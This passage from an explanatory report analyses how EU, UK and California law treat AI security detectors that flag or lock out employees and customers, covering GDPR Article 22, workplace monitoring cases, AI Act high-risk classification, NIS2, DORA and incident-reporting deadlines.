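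If the firm relies on the contract exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards. Article 22 also sharply restricts decisions based on special categories of data, so the firm should keep signs of illness or union membership out of the score.

The firm could often avoid needing an exception by limiting the automated block. The detector could stop the finance employee from downloading more files but leave her email working, and the block could expire after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it. This would contain most of the damage from a stolen password, and the firm would have a good argument that such a short restriction does not significantly affect her.

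### What counts as human involvement?

European data protection authorities' guidelines from 2018 require more than a token review, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO draft also requires the reviewer to understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data and step in before the decision takes effect. Under the draft, occasional spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. By this standard, a suspension at 11 p.m. that an analyst reviews the next morning is solely automated, although the review is still a useful safeguard.

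Analysts often lack the time to review every alert properly. If an analyst needs five minutes for each of the 1,010 daily alerts in the earlier example, the team needs 84 hours a day, or about 11 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Three analysts would have less than a minute and a half per alert, which is hardly enough to find out whether a customer is travelling. A language-model agent could investigate first, which may save time, but its review does not count as human involvement.

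The firm can check whether analysts are actually reviewing the tool's decisions by recording how often they disagree with it. If only 1% of flagged logins are malicious, careful reviewers should reject about 99% of the proposed lockouts. If they approve nearly all of them, either the detector is far more accurate than in this example or the analysts are approving lockouts without examining them. The firm can find out which by giving a sample of approved lockouts to a second analyst who cannot see the tool's score.

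### The United Kingdom and California

The UK and California give companies more freedom than Article 22 does, provided people can challenge the result. Neither gives ordinary companies a general exception for security.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for significant automated decisions | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, with some restrictions | Allowed with notice and a right to opt out |
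| What a person can demand | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Much the same | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human if the business offers one instead |
| Treatment of security | A law can authorise the decision | Special exemption for law enforcement only | Businesses may withhold details that would weaken security |

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules that took full effect on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK payments firm could therefore lock a customer out automatically without showing that its contract requires the lockout. It would still have to tell the customer about the decision, hear objections and provide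 human intervention on request.

The Act prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means if they rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a listed set of purposes for which companies can skip the usual balancing test. The list includes detecting and preventing crime, which a security team might want to rely on. A firm that wants its detector to lock people out should instead rely on ordinary legitimate interest and do the balancing test.

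Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation. They must then have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This approach would suit automated security responses well, but private companies cannot use it.

Critics think the new rules leave people with too little protection. In *Briefing* (2025), delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argued that the bill removed important protections and that the rights should extend to partly automated decisions. Extending them would help the employee whose suspension an analyst approved in 90 seconds, since she would not have to prove the review was meaningless. The concern has some basis because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human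 involvement inconsistently. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, and the government can also define meaningful involvement by regulation.

The rules on automated decisions in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. Companies must comply with these rules from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Significant decisions include denying someone the ability to transfer money and suspending or dismissing a worker. Suspending a computer account probably does not count as suspending a worker, although someone who loses shifts because she cannot log in could argue that it does.

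The regulations exclude firewalls, anti-virus and anti-malware software, but only if these tools "do not replace human decisionmaking". The exclusion therefore covers a firewall that filters traffic, but not a detector that decides alone whether a customer may send money. Practical Privacy's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* notes that exceptions in the underlying statute exempt some significant decisions from the rules. One exception covers personal information subject to the federal financial privacy law, so the rules will not apply to many decisions about bank and payment customers.

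An earlier draft of the rules let companies refuse an opt-out if they needed the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety. The CPPA deleted this exception, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the exception had been intended for kinds of profiling the final rules no longer cover. The agency also considered two other provisions sufficient. A company can reject an opt-out request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent, and it need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

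Companies that use detectors should offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. An opt-out would let an employee who planned to steal data exempt herself in advance, and her request would not necessarily be fraudulent. But an appeal may be too slow for a locked-out customer, who needs an answer within hours, because the regulations generally give companies 45 days to answer requests.

The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use. According to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, an early compromise text in the Council of the EU dropped the rewrite.

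### Monitoring employees

An employer can break the law by monitoring alone, because monitoring can violate an employee's privacy. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for several days in 2007, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using its equipment privately. He knew that the company banned private use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

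The court held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It listed what national courts should examine in such cases:

1. whether the employer clearly told employees about the monitoring in advance
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
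3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked
5. what consequences the employee faced
6. whether there were safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice

The payments firm does fairly well on several of these points if it tells staff about the detector and records file counts rather than messages. It does worse on the second point because it monitors all 3,000 employees continuously. The consequences also matter more now than in 2007, when someone had to read the transcript before dismissing Bărbulescu.

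Advance notice is not always required. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where the manager had found large stock losses. The cameras covered the checkouts for ten days, and the supermarket dismissed the cashiers caught stealing. A reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and substantial losses justified the secrecy. By analogy, the payments firm could secretly examine the finance employee's activity more closely after the 400 files, but the general risk of theft would not justify secretly monitoring everyone.

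German employers also need the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this to include any technology suitable for such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A detector that records what each user does is therefore covered. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

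This gives staff more influence over the details than data protection law does. A works agreement can specify who may look up the name behind an alert, when a lockout expires and whether managers may use security logs in disciplinary cases. It cannot weaken data protection, because the CJEU held in *MK v K GmbH* (2024) that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general requirements. The vendor's new investigation agent would probably require further negotiation, since it adds another way to examine what employees do.

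Regulators have also fined employers over logs and metadata (information about a message other than its content). In December 2022, the Italian data protection authority fined the Lazio region €100,000. The region suspected that someone in its legal department was leaking confidential information, so it examined the staff's email metadata, including times, recipients and subject lines. It had kept such data for 180 days. In 2025, the authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 in a case involving email metadata kept for 90 days and web browsing logs kept for 12 months.

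The Italian authority's 2024 guidance says that employers should generally keep email metadata for no more than 21 days to run and secure the email system. Keeping it longer may require an agreement with the unions or permission from the labour inspectorate. Twenty-one days is very short for a security team, since an intruder can remain undetected for months and investigators then need old logs. An employer that needs older logs would do better to negotiate a longer period, with strict limits on who can open the older records, than to keep everything without seeking approval.

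In December 2024, the French regulator CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for more intrusive monitoring of its employees. The company used software that measured their inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers, and it continuously recorded video and sound in the office. It wanted to measure working time and productivity and to prevent theft. A detector that collected similar data would face many of the same objections, even if it were used only for security.

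### Employers' security case and less intrusive alternatives

Employers have a serious argument for behaviour analytics. Firewalls and malware scanners may miss an employee who steals data, because she uses her own password to open files she is allowed to open. They may also miss an intruder with a stolen password, whose activity looks much the same. A company that notices the theft only when the files appear for sale has failed to protect its customers, whose privacy matters as much as its employees'.

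Unions and privacy advocates can reply that firms can prevent many thefts without profiling anyone. The payments firm could limit all finance staff to 100 files an hour and require a colleague's approval for more. The finance employee normally opens 30, with a standard deviation of 10, so she would almost never reach the limit, but a thief would have to stop at 100 files instead of 400. The firm would not need to know where she usually works or when she logs in. Because the limit is fixed and applies to everyone, it also avoids most of the problems under Article 22.

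A patient thief could copy 60 files an hour for eight hours a day, taking 2,400 in a working week without reaching the limit. Behaviour analytics could detect that her hourly count stayed three standard deviations above her average. The firm therefore has a reasonable case for using behaviour analytics on systems that hold customer records or move money, after it has set sensible limits on access, but a much weaker case for using it on the canteen booking system.

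If the evidence points to the finance employee, someone should investigate before the firm disciplines her. California now explicitly requires this. Senate Bill 947 prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The bill also entitles workers to know whether their employer used AI to discipline them and to ask for the data behind the decision (California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

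For the payments firm, corroboration would mean checking whether she was abroad, what the 400 files contained and whether they left the company. The firm should also call her, since a phone call could quickly settle the matter if she was preparing the annual accounts from a hotel. It should keep the detector's scores out of her performance reviews, because using them there would be hard to reconcile with their security purpose and could bring the tool into the AI Act's employment category.

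## Is a detector a high-risk system under the EU AI Act?

A detector that only looks for attacks is probably not a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. It may become one if it evaluates employees, protects people or equipment from physical harm, or forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, test it and complete a conformity assessment before selling it, while providers of most other AI systems have few duties under the Act.

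A company can classify a tool by answering five questions:

1. Is it an AI system? The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A signature rule written entirely by a person probably falls outside.
2. Is it a safety component in critical infrastructure?
3. Does it have another use listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers?
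4. If the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Is it a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or such a product itself?

The tool is high-risk if it has a listed use and no exemption applies, or if the answer to question 5 is yes.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May. It was due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December, though Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects one by the end of the year (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.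 The draft also predates the EU's July amendments to the Act.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Payments are not on this list, so the payments firm's detector falls outside the category. The US cloud company's detector could fall inside it, because digital infrastructure includes cloud and data centre services.

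The European Commission narrows the category further, to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A vendor may not know which of its customers have that status, since they do not have to disclose it. The Commission says vendors can choose to meet the requirements for high-risk systems anyway, and customers can demand this in their contracts without giving the reason.

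The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, clarified that a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A part performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

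Recital 55 of the AI Act adds that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's examples include AI honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers, and tools that detect unauthorised access or stolen data. The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which would cover most attacks.

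The draft's examples from electricity grids and cloud computing centres show where the Commission would draw the line:

| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a grid's communication networks for intrusions and malware | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
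| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Warning a control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and takes no action itself |
| Protecting a site's perimeter with cameras, radar and drone control | Yes | Directly protects the physical infrastructure |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Directly protects people and the building |

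The two anomaly detectors are hard to distinguish because both help a person make decisions about the grid. The best explanation for the difference is that operators depend on one for critical functions, while the other only offers extra information. The European Commission also considers whether a backup system could prevent the harm. But its examples are not fully consistent. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, yet its list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations.

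### Tools for both security and operations

A tool with both security and operational uses is not "solely" for cybersecurity, so recital 55 does not exclude it. To be high-risk, it must still be a safety component. A detector that also forecasts the load on a company's servers, for example, has two purposes, and neither concerns physical safety.

Suppose instead that a water company buys a detector that monitors its network and the commands sent to its chemical dosing equipment. Flagging an unfamiliar login to a control computer is cybersecurity. If the detector also blocks any command that would add a dangerous amount of chlorine, it protects people's health, whether an attacker sent the command or an engineer sent it by mistake. The detector would then probably be a safety component, even if the vendor sells it as a security product.

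A detector that responds to attacks automatically is harder to classify. It might mistake a maintenance session for an attack and isolate the computer that operators need to close a valve. Its intended purpose is only security, but such a malfunction could injure someone. Under Article 6(1b), which the European Union added in July, AI systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components. Recital 55 supports the opposite conclusion, but a recital cannot override an article. The vendor could reply that Annex III covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and that it never intended the detector to be used as one.

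The grid monitor excluded in the Commission's draft example alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. The Commission has not said whether a tool that can disconnect those systems would also be excluded.

A vendor cannot avoid high-risk classification just by dividing a product into modules. The European Commission would assess modules together if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual case, and it applies the same approach to linked AI agents. Genuinely separate functions can stay outside the high-risk category. Adding a human approval step does not change the category either, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose.

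### Insider-threat tools and the employment category

Recital 55 does not exempt a tool that falls into the employment category in point 4 of Annex III. That category covers AI systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, promotion or dismissal, or "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

A malware scanner does neither. An insider-threat tool that ranks staff by how likely they are to steal data probably does, because it evaluates their behaviour over time. The payments firm's detector is between the two. Its vendor could argue that the tool checks for stolen accounts and ignores how well employees work. But behaviour analytics still evaluates what employees do at work. The argument is fairly convincing for stolen passwords, but weaker if the vendor also sells the tool to catch dishonest staff.

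How a provider markets a detector can therefore affect whether it is high-risk. The European Commission would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses if the provider does not consistently exclude them. Terms of service that prohibit use by personnel departments would not be enough if the provider advertised on its website that the detector identifies "problem employees".

If the detector does fall into this category, the exemptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to help. They cover four kinds of AI system:

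- systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting records into a common format
- systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed
- systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- systems that prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

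The third exemption concerns anomalies in people's decisions, such as a teacher's grading, and a login from an unusual country is not a decision of that kind. The European Commission also says that scoring data usually goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that evaluating a specific case goes beyond a preparatory one. A detector that gives the finance employee a score of 92 would not qualify for either of those exemptions.

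None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Behaviour analytics almost certainly meets this definition when it builds a baseline for an individual. To avoid high-risk classification, the vendor therefore has to show that its tool is outside the employment category.

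A firm can also make a tool high-risk by changing its use. If the payments firm's personnel department started using the detector's scores in performance reviews, the firm would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document and assess a model that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The original vendor must normally help, but the EU's July amendments exempt a vendor that clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

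The Act bans inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. A detector that used typing rhythm to identify stressed employees could therefore be illegal. One that looked for angry language in their messages would avoid the ban but might still count as high-risk under the employment category.

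Annex III has no equivalent category for customers. It covers AI that assesses creditworthiness but expressly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A detector that only locks customers out of their payment accounts would therefore not normally be high-risk.

### Security components of regulated products

A tool outside Annex III can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), which concerns products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require a third-party conformity assessment.

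In the draft's chapter on this route, the European Commission confirms that cybersecurity tools can fall within it. The Commission says that an AI component used for cybersecurity may be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, and that recital 55's exclusion of such components applies only in critical infrastructure. Failures include false positives, false negatives, outages and gradual loss of accuracy.

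A detector built into a hospital infusion pump would probably be high-risk if it disconnected the pump from the network during a suspected attack. A false positive could stop the pump from receiving a new dose setting, which could harm the patient, and pumps of this kind need an outside assessment under medical device law. The detector would not have to run inside the pump, since the Commission includes components supplied as remote services. A general detector that monitors the hospital's whole network, including its pumps, is probably not a component of the pump.

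This route does not cover most standalone security software. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment for some security products, but it is not among the laws in Annex I. The European Union also clarified in July that an assessment required solely because of risks other than health and safety does not count, so a router that needs one only for its network security should not fall under this route.

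Some makers of regulated products can assess the products themselves if they apply official technical standards. Under the draft guidelines, the AI can be high-risk even when the manufacturer has this option. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), considers this a broad reading that includes more AI systems than businesses may have assumed. The July amendments keep the option to self-assess, but manufacturers must also apply standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's requirements.

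### What high-risk status would require

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for the system itself, and the provider must ensure that the system meets them:

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Test what happens when it blocks the wrong person or machine |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check for bias | Include people who travel or work at night in the training and test data |
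| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the model, its tests and planned changes |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Log the alerts and the automated responses |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | State the error rates and known weaknesses |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let an analyst understand, override and stop the tool |
| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Stop an attacker from slowly teaching the tool that theft is normal |

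The provider must also have a quality management system, monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. For an employment system, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself and must then register the system in an EU database. The European Union has now written into the AI Act that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Breaching the main high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

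The payments firm, as deployer, would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs. It would have to ensure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also have to tell staff and their representatives before using the tool at work, and tell people when the tool helps make decisions about them.

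Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action in advance. A high-risk detector could suspend the finance employee's account automatically, provided the human oversight matched the risk. Article 22 of the GDPR might prevent this, however.

### Duties for other detectors

If the detector is not high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 do not apply, but some other duties do. The vendor and the firm must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate the tool. Since the European Union softened this duty in July, neither has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The bans on certain uses and the transparency rules for AI that interacts with people also apply. For example, if an AI agent messages the finance employee to ask whether she is travelling, the agent's provider must ensure that she knows she is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

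The transparency rule fits AI honeypots badly. An agent that chats with intruders to learn their methods is not high-risk under the draft, but disclosing that it is AI would ruin the deception. The Act exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes from this rule, but a private company may not have that authorisation.

A vendor that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Neither duty applies if the vendor concludes that its tool is outside Annex III, but it should still record its reasoning, because authorities can review the classification and fine a vendor that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

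### When the high-risk rules start

The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered through Annex I.

Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. That standard covers quality management, so vendors still have no official standard for testing a detector's accuracy or oversight.

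Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the first unit of a model before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption helps security vendors less than makers of slow-changing products, because a detector without updates soon misses new attacks. As with the impact assessment, adding an investigation agent probably counts as a significant change, while adding a new list of malicious domains probably does not. Retraining the model may or may not count, depending on how much its behaviour changes.

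### Should cybersecurity tools be excluded?

The main argument for recital 55 is that the critical-infrastructure category deals with physical danger, to which most security tools are only indirectly connected. A detector that misses a phishing email, for example, does not by itself cause physical harm. Vendors also need to respond quickly to new attacks, and a fresh conformity assessment after a major redesign could leave customers exposed. This concern is valid but limited, because the Act lets providers of continuously learning systems plan changes in advance and include them in the original assessment.

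Critics can point out that tools able to lock people out are not scrutinized before sale. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the payments firm's detector locks out night workers more often than their colleagues. The GDPR covers part of this problem, but it puts most of the responsibility on the firm, which may know little about how the vendor trained the model.

Annex III has no category for tools that cut people off from accounts they depend on, so deleting recital 55 would not help a locked-out customer. Payments would still not be listed as critical infrastructure, and losing access to an account is not physical harm.

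The objection is much stronger for tools that can act on industrial equipment. Under the draft, an AI camera system that protects a power station's fence is high-risk, but a tool that looks for intruders in the station's network is not, even though missing either kind of intruder could lead to the same blackout. The exclusion makes sense for a detector that only sends alerts, but it is hard to justify for one that can disconnect a power station's controls.

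## What do European cybersecurity laws require of the tool's user and its maker?

European cybersecurity laws require many companies to monitor their systems, respond to attacks and report serious ones within hours or days. Companies that make security tools must design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. In practice, these laws require a lot of automated detection, but none requires AI or a tool that blocks people by itself.

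### NIS2 and the rules for cloud companies

NIS2 mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risks, considering the state of the art, the cost and the likely harm. It lists ten areas, including supply-chain security, staff training and incident handling, which NIS2 defines as including detection. It leaves the choice of tools to each organisation.

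Cloud companies face more detailed rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (European Commission, 2024) applies directly in every EU country to cloud providers, data centres, managed security service providers (companies that handle security for others) and several other digital businesses. In the running example, it covers the US cloud company's services in the EU. It probably also covers the vendor, which runs the detector as an online service, unless the vendor is a small business.

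These companies must:

- automate their monitoring "to the extent feasible" and carry it out continuously or at intervals
- monitor in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives
- log events such as logins, administrators' actions and any pause in the logging itself, where appropriate
- equip their systems with detection and response software, where appropriate
- ensure a qualified and timely response to alarms

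A company may skip a measure that is required only "where appropriate", but it must document why. A cloud company with thousands of servers would struggle to justify checking its logs by hand.

Companies must also test and assess changes to software in use before making them, in line with their risk assessment, and document the changes. This is difficult if a vendor updates its detection model every week. A cloud company could try each update on a few machines first, or let the new model only raise alerts for several days before allowing it to block anything.

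The regulation requires companies to keep logs for a "predefined period" but does not set its length. An employer in Italy therefore could not simply cite the regulation to justify keeping email metadata far beyond the 21 days that the Italian data protection authority recommends.

### Balancing false positives and missed attacks

A company usually cannot minimise false positives and missed attacks at the same time. In the earlier example with a million customer logins a day, the detector catches 9.9 of 10 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alerts. Suppose that with a higher threshold, it would raise only 100 false alerts but catch only 8 attacks. The company would avoid 900 false alerts and miss 1.9 more attacks a day, so the higher threshold is better only if a missed attack does less harm than about 470 false alerts (900 / 1.9).

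The right threshold depends on what the tool does after an alert. If it asks the customer for a code, which takes 30 seconds, 470 false alerts take up about four hours of customers' time in total. A stolen account is almost certainly worse, so the company should keep the lower threshold. If the tool locks customers out for two hours, the same alerts add up to 940 hours of lockouts, and the higher threshold may be better. A company can therefore use a low threshold for requesting a code and a higher one for a lockout.

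The European Commission sets no maximum for false positives or false negatives and does not explain how to weigh them against each other. A company should write down its own estimate and the reasons for it. The duty to minimise false positives was probably meant to make monitoring effective, but it also partly protects people whom a detector wrongly flags.

### DORA and the payments firm

The payments firm has to follow DORA, which has applied since January 2025. NIS2 lists banks, trading venues and clearing houses, but not payment companies that are not banks. Even if the firm had a banking licence, DORA would replace NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting, because sector-specific EU laws take precedence when their requirements are at least equivalent. NIS2 still matters to the firm because it covers the cloud company and probably the vendor.

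Article 10 of DORA requires financial firms to detect anomalous activity promptly. They must have several layers of control, set alert thresholds and automatically alert the staff who respond to incidents. They must also devote enough resources to monitoring user activity.

A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, requires firms to have tools that generate alerts about anomalous behaviour, at least for systems that support critical or important functions. Firms must prioritise those alerts so that staff can handle them in time, including outside working hours. They also need automated alerts, based on predefined rules, for gaps in their logs or signs of tampering. For example, such a rule would trigger an alert if only ten of a company's twelve login servers were sending records.

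DORA requires firms to test their detection mechanisms regularly. All but the smallest firms must also test, at least once a year, every system that supports critical or important functions. Supervisors select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These firms normally undergo the test every three years.

These exercises can show how many attacks a detector misses, which most firms cannot learn from their few real intrusions. If testers try 20 techniques and the tool detects 14, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, even if the techniques are representative of real attacks. The firm would learn more from the six missed techniques than from the percentage.

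### Do these laws require automated detection?

The payments firm needs automated detection because DORA expressly requires automatic alerts. Cloud companies need it wherever feasible. Other organisations under NIS2 need it mainly because of the volume of data. If 3,000 employees each generate 2,000 records a day, and an analyst needs five seconds per record, reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours a day, or over 1,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

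However, automated detection does not have to use AI. A signature rule is automated, and so is an alert that fires whenever someone opens more than 100 files in an hour. A company could satisfy much of DORA and NIS2 with rules that any administrator can read.

The best argument that the law requires AI relies on the words "state of the art" in Article 21 of NIS2. Recital 89 encourages organisations to adopt AI or machine learning where appropriate. If most similar companies used behaviour analytics, and one without it failed to notice a stolen password for months, a supervisor could reasonably ask why. The company could reply that it had issued physical security keys and strictly limited access to files. It could also cite the shortcomings that practitioners reported in the SANS Institute's AI survey.

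The company's reply is persuasive for now, especially for smaller organisations, but it will weaken if AI tools improve and spread. It is even harder to argue that the law requires automatic blocking, because DORA mentions automated isolation of affected systems only as an option. The payments firm therefore could not defend a wrongful lockout by claiming that cybersecurity law required it.

### Four sets of reporting deadlines

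One attack can require reports under four laws:

| Law | Who reports to whom | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The affected organisation, to its national incident response team or authority | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second report |
| DORA | The financial firm, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the second report |
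| GDPR | The controller, to its data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Further details as they emerge | No separate deadline |
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | The product's maker, to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
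| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | The same | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second report |

If a financial firm only realises after the first 24 hours that an incident is major, it has four hours from that point.

The deadline for reporting an incident normally starts when an organisation becomes aware of it, not when a tool raises an alert. Under NIS2, the European Commission considers an organisation aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". The EDPB uses almost the same test for the GDPR. If every alert started the deadline, a company with 1,000 false alerts a day would have to report constantly. But an organisation must assess suspicious events promptly, and an authority can see from the detector's logs how long an alert went unread.

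The threshold for reporting also varies. Under DORA, an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves malicious access that could lead to data loss, or if it meets at least two other criteria, such as costs above €100,000. A cloud company must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of the service's data, however few customers are affected.

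The 30-minute rule applies even when there is no attacker. If the cloud company's detector misclassifies a software update as an attack and isolates the login servers, the service could be unavailable to everyone for 40 minutes. The company would then have to report the outage caused by the false positive.

### One breach, ten reports

Suppose the finance employee was not travelling, and an intruder used an unknown flaw in the detector's laptop software to take over her account and copy 400 files containing customers' bank details. The flaw also let the intruder into the vendor's cloud service, which stored telemetry from several of the vendor's customers.

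- **Tuesday, 23:00:** The detector suspends her account.
- **Wednesday, 01:00:** An analyst confirms that an intruder copied the files. The firm is now aware of the breach.
- **Wednesday, 03:00:** The firm classifies the incident as major, so its first DORA report is due by 07:00.
- **Wednesday, 15:00:** After a call from the firm, the vendor confirms the flaw and the intrusion into its own service.
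- **Thursday, 15:00:** The vendor's first reports are due under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.
- **Saturday, 01:00:** The firm's GDPR report is due.
- **Saturday, 07:00:** The firm's second DORA report is due if it sent the first at the deadline.
- **Saturday, 15:00:** The vendor's second reports are due under both laws.

The final DORA and NIS2 reports follow about a month later. The vendor's final report on the flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. That makes ten reports, four from the firm and six from the vendor. The vendor may have to file more if the attack also counts as a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act. The firm must also tell its customers if the theft puts them at high risk, and the vendor must warn the affected users of its software.

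The vendor's early warning is especially useful, because every other customer with the same software may be vulnerable. Overlapping reports are harder to justify, since the people writing them may also be trying to contain the attack. The European Commission has proposed a single reporting point. Until one exists, the firm and its vendor should agree in advance who will tell whom and prepare templates for each report.

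### What makers must do under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duties already apply to them.

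From December 2027, the detector's maker will have to assess the product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The maker must also provide a secure default configuration, keep a list of the product's software components, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. A maker that breaches the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

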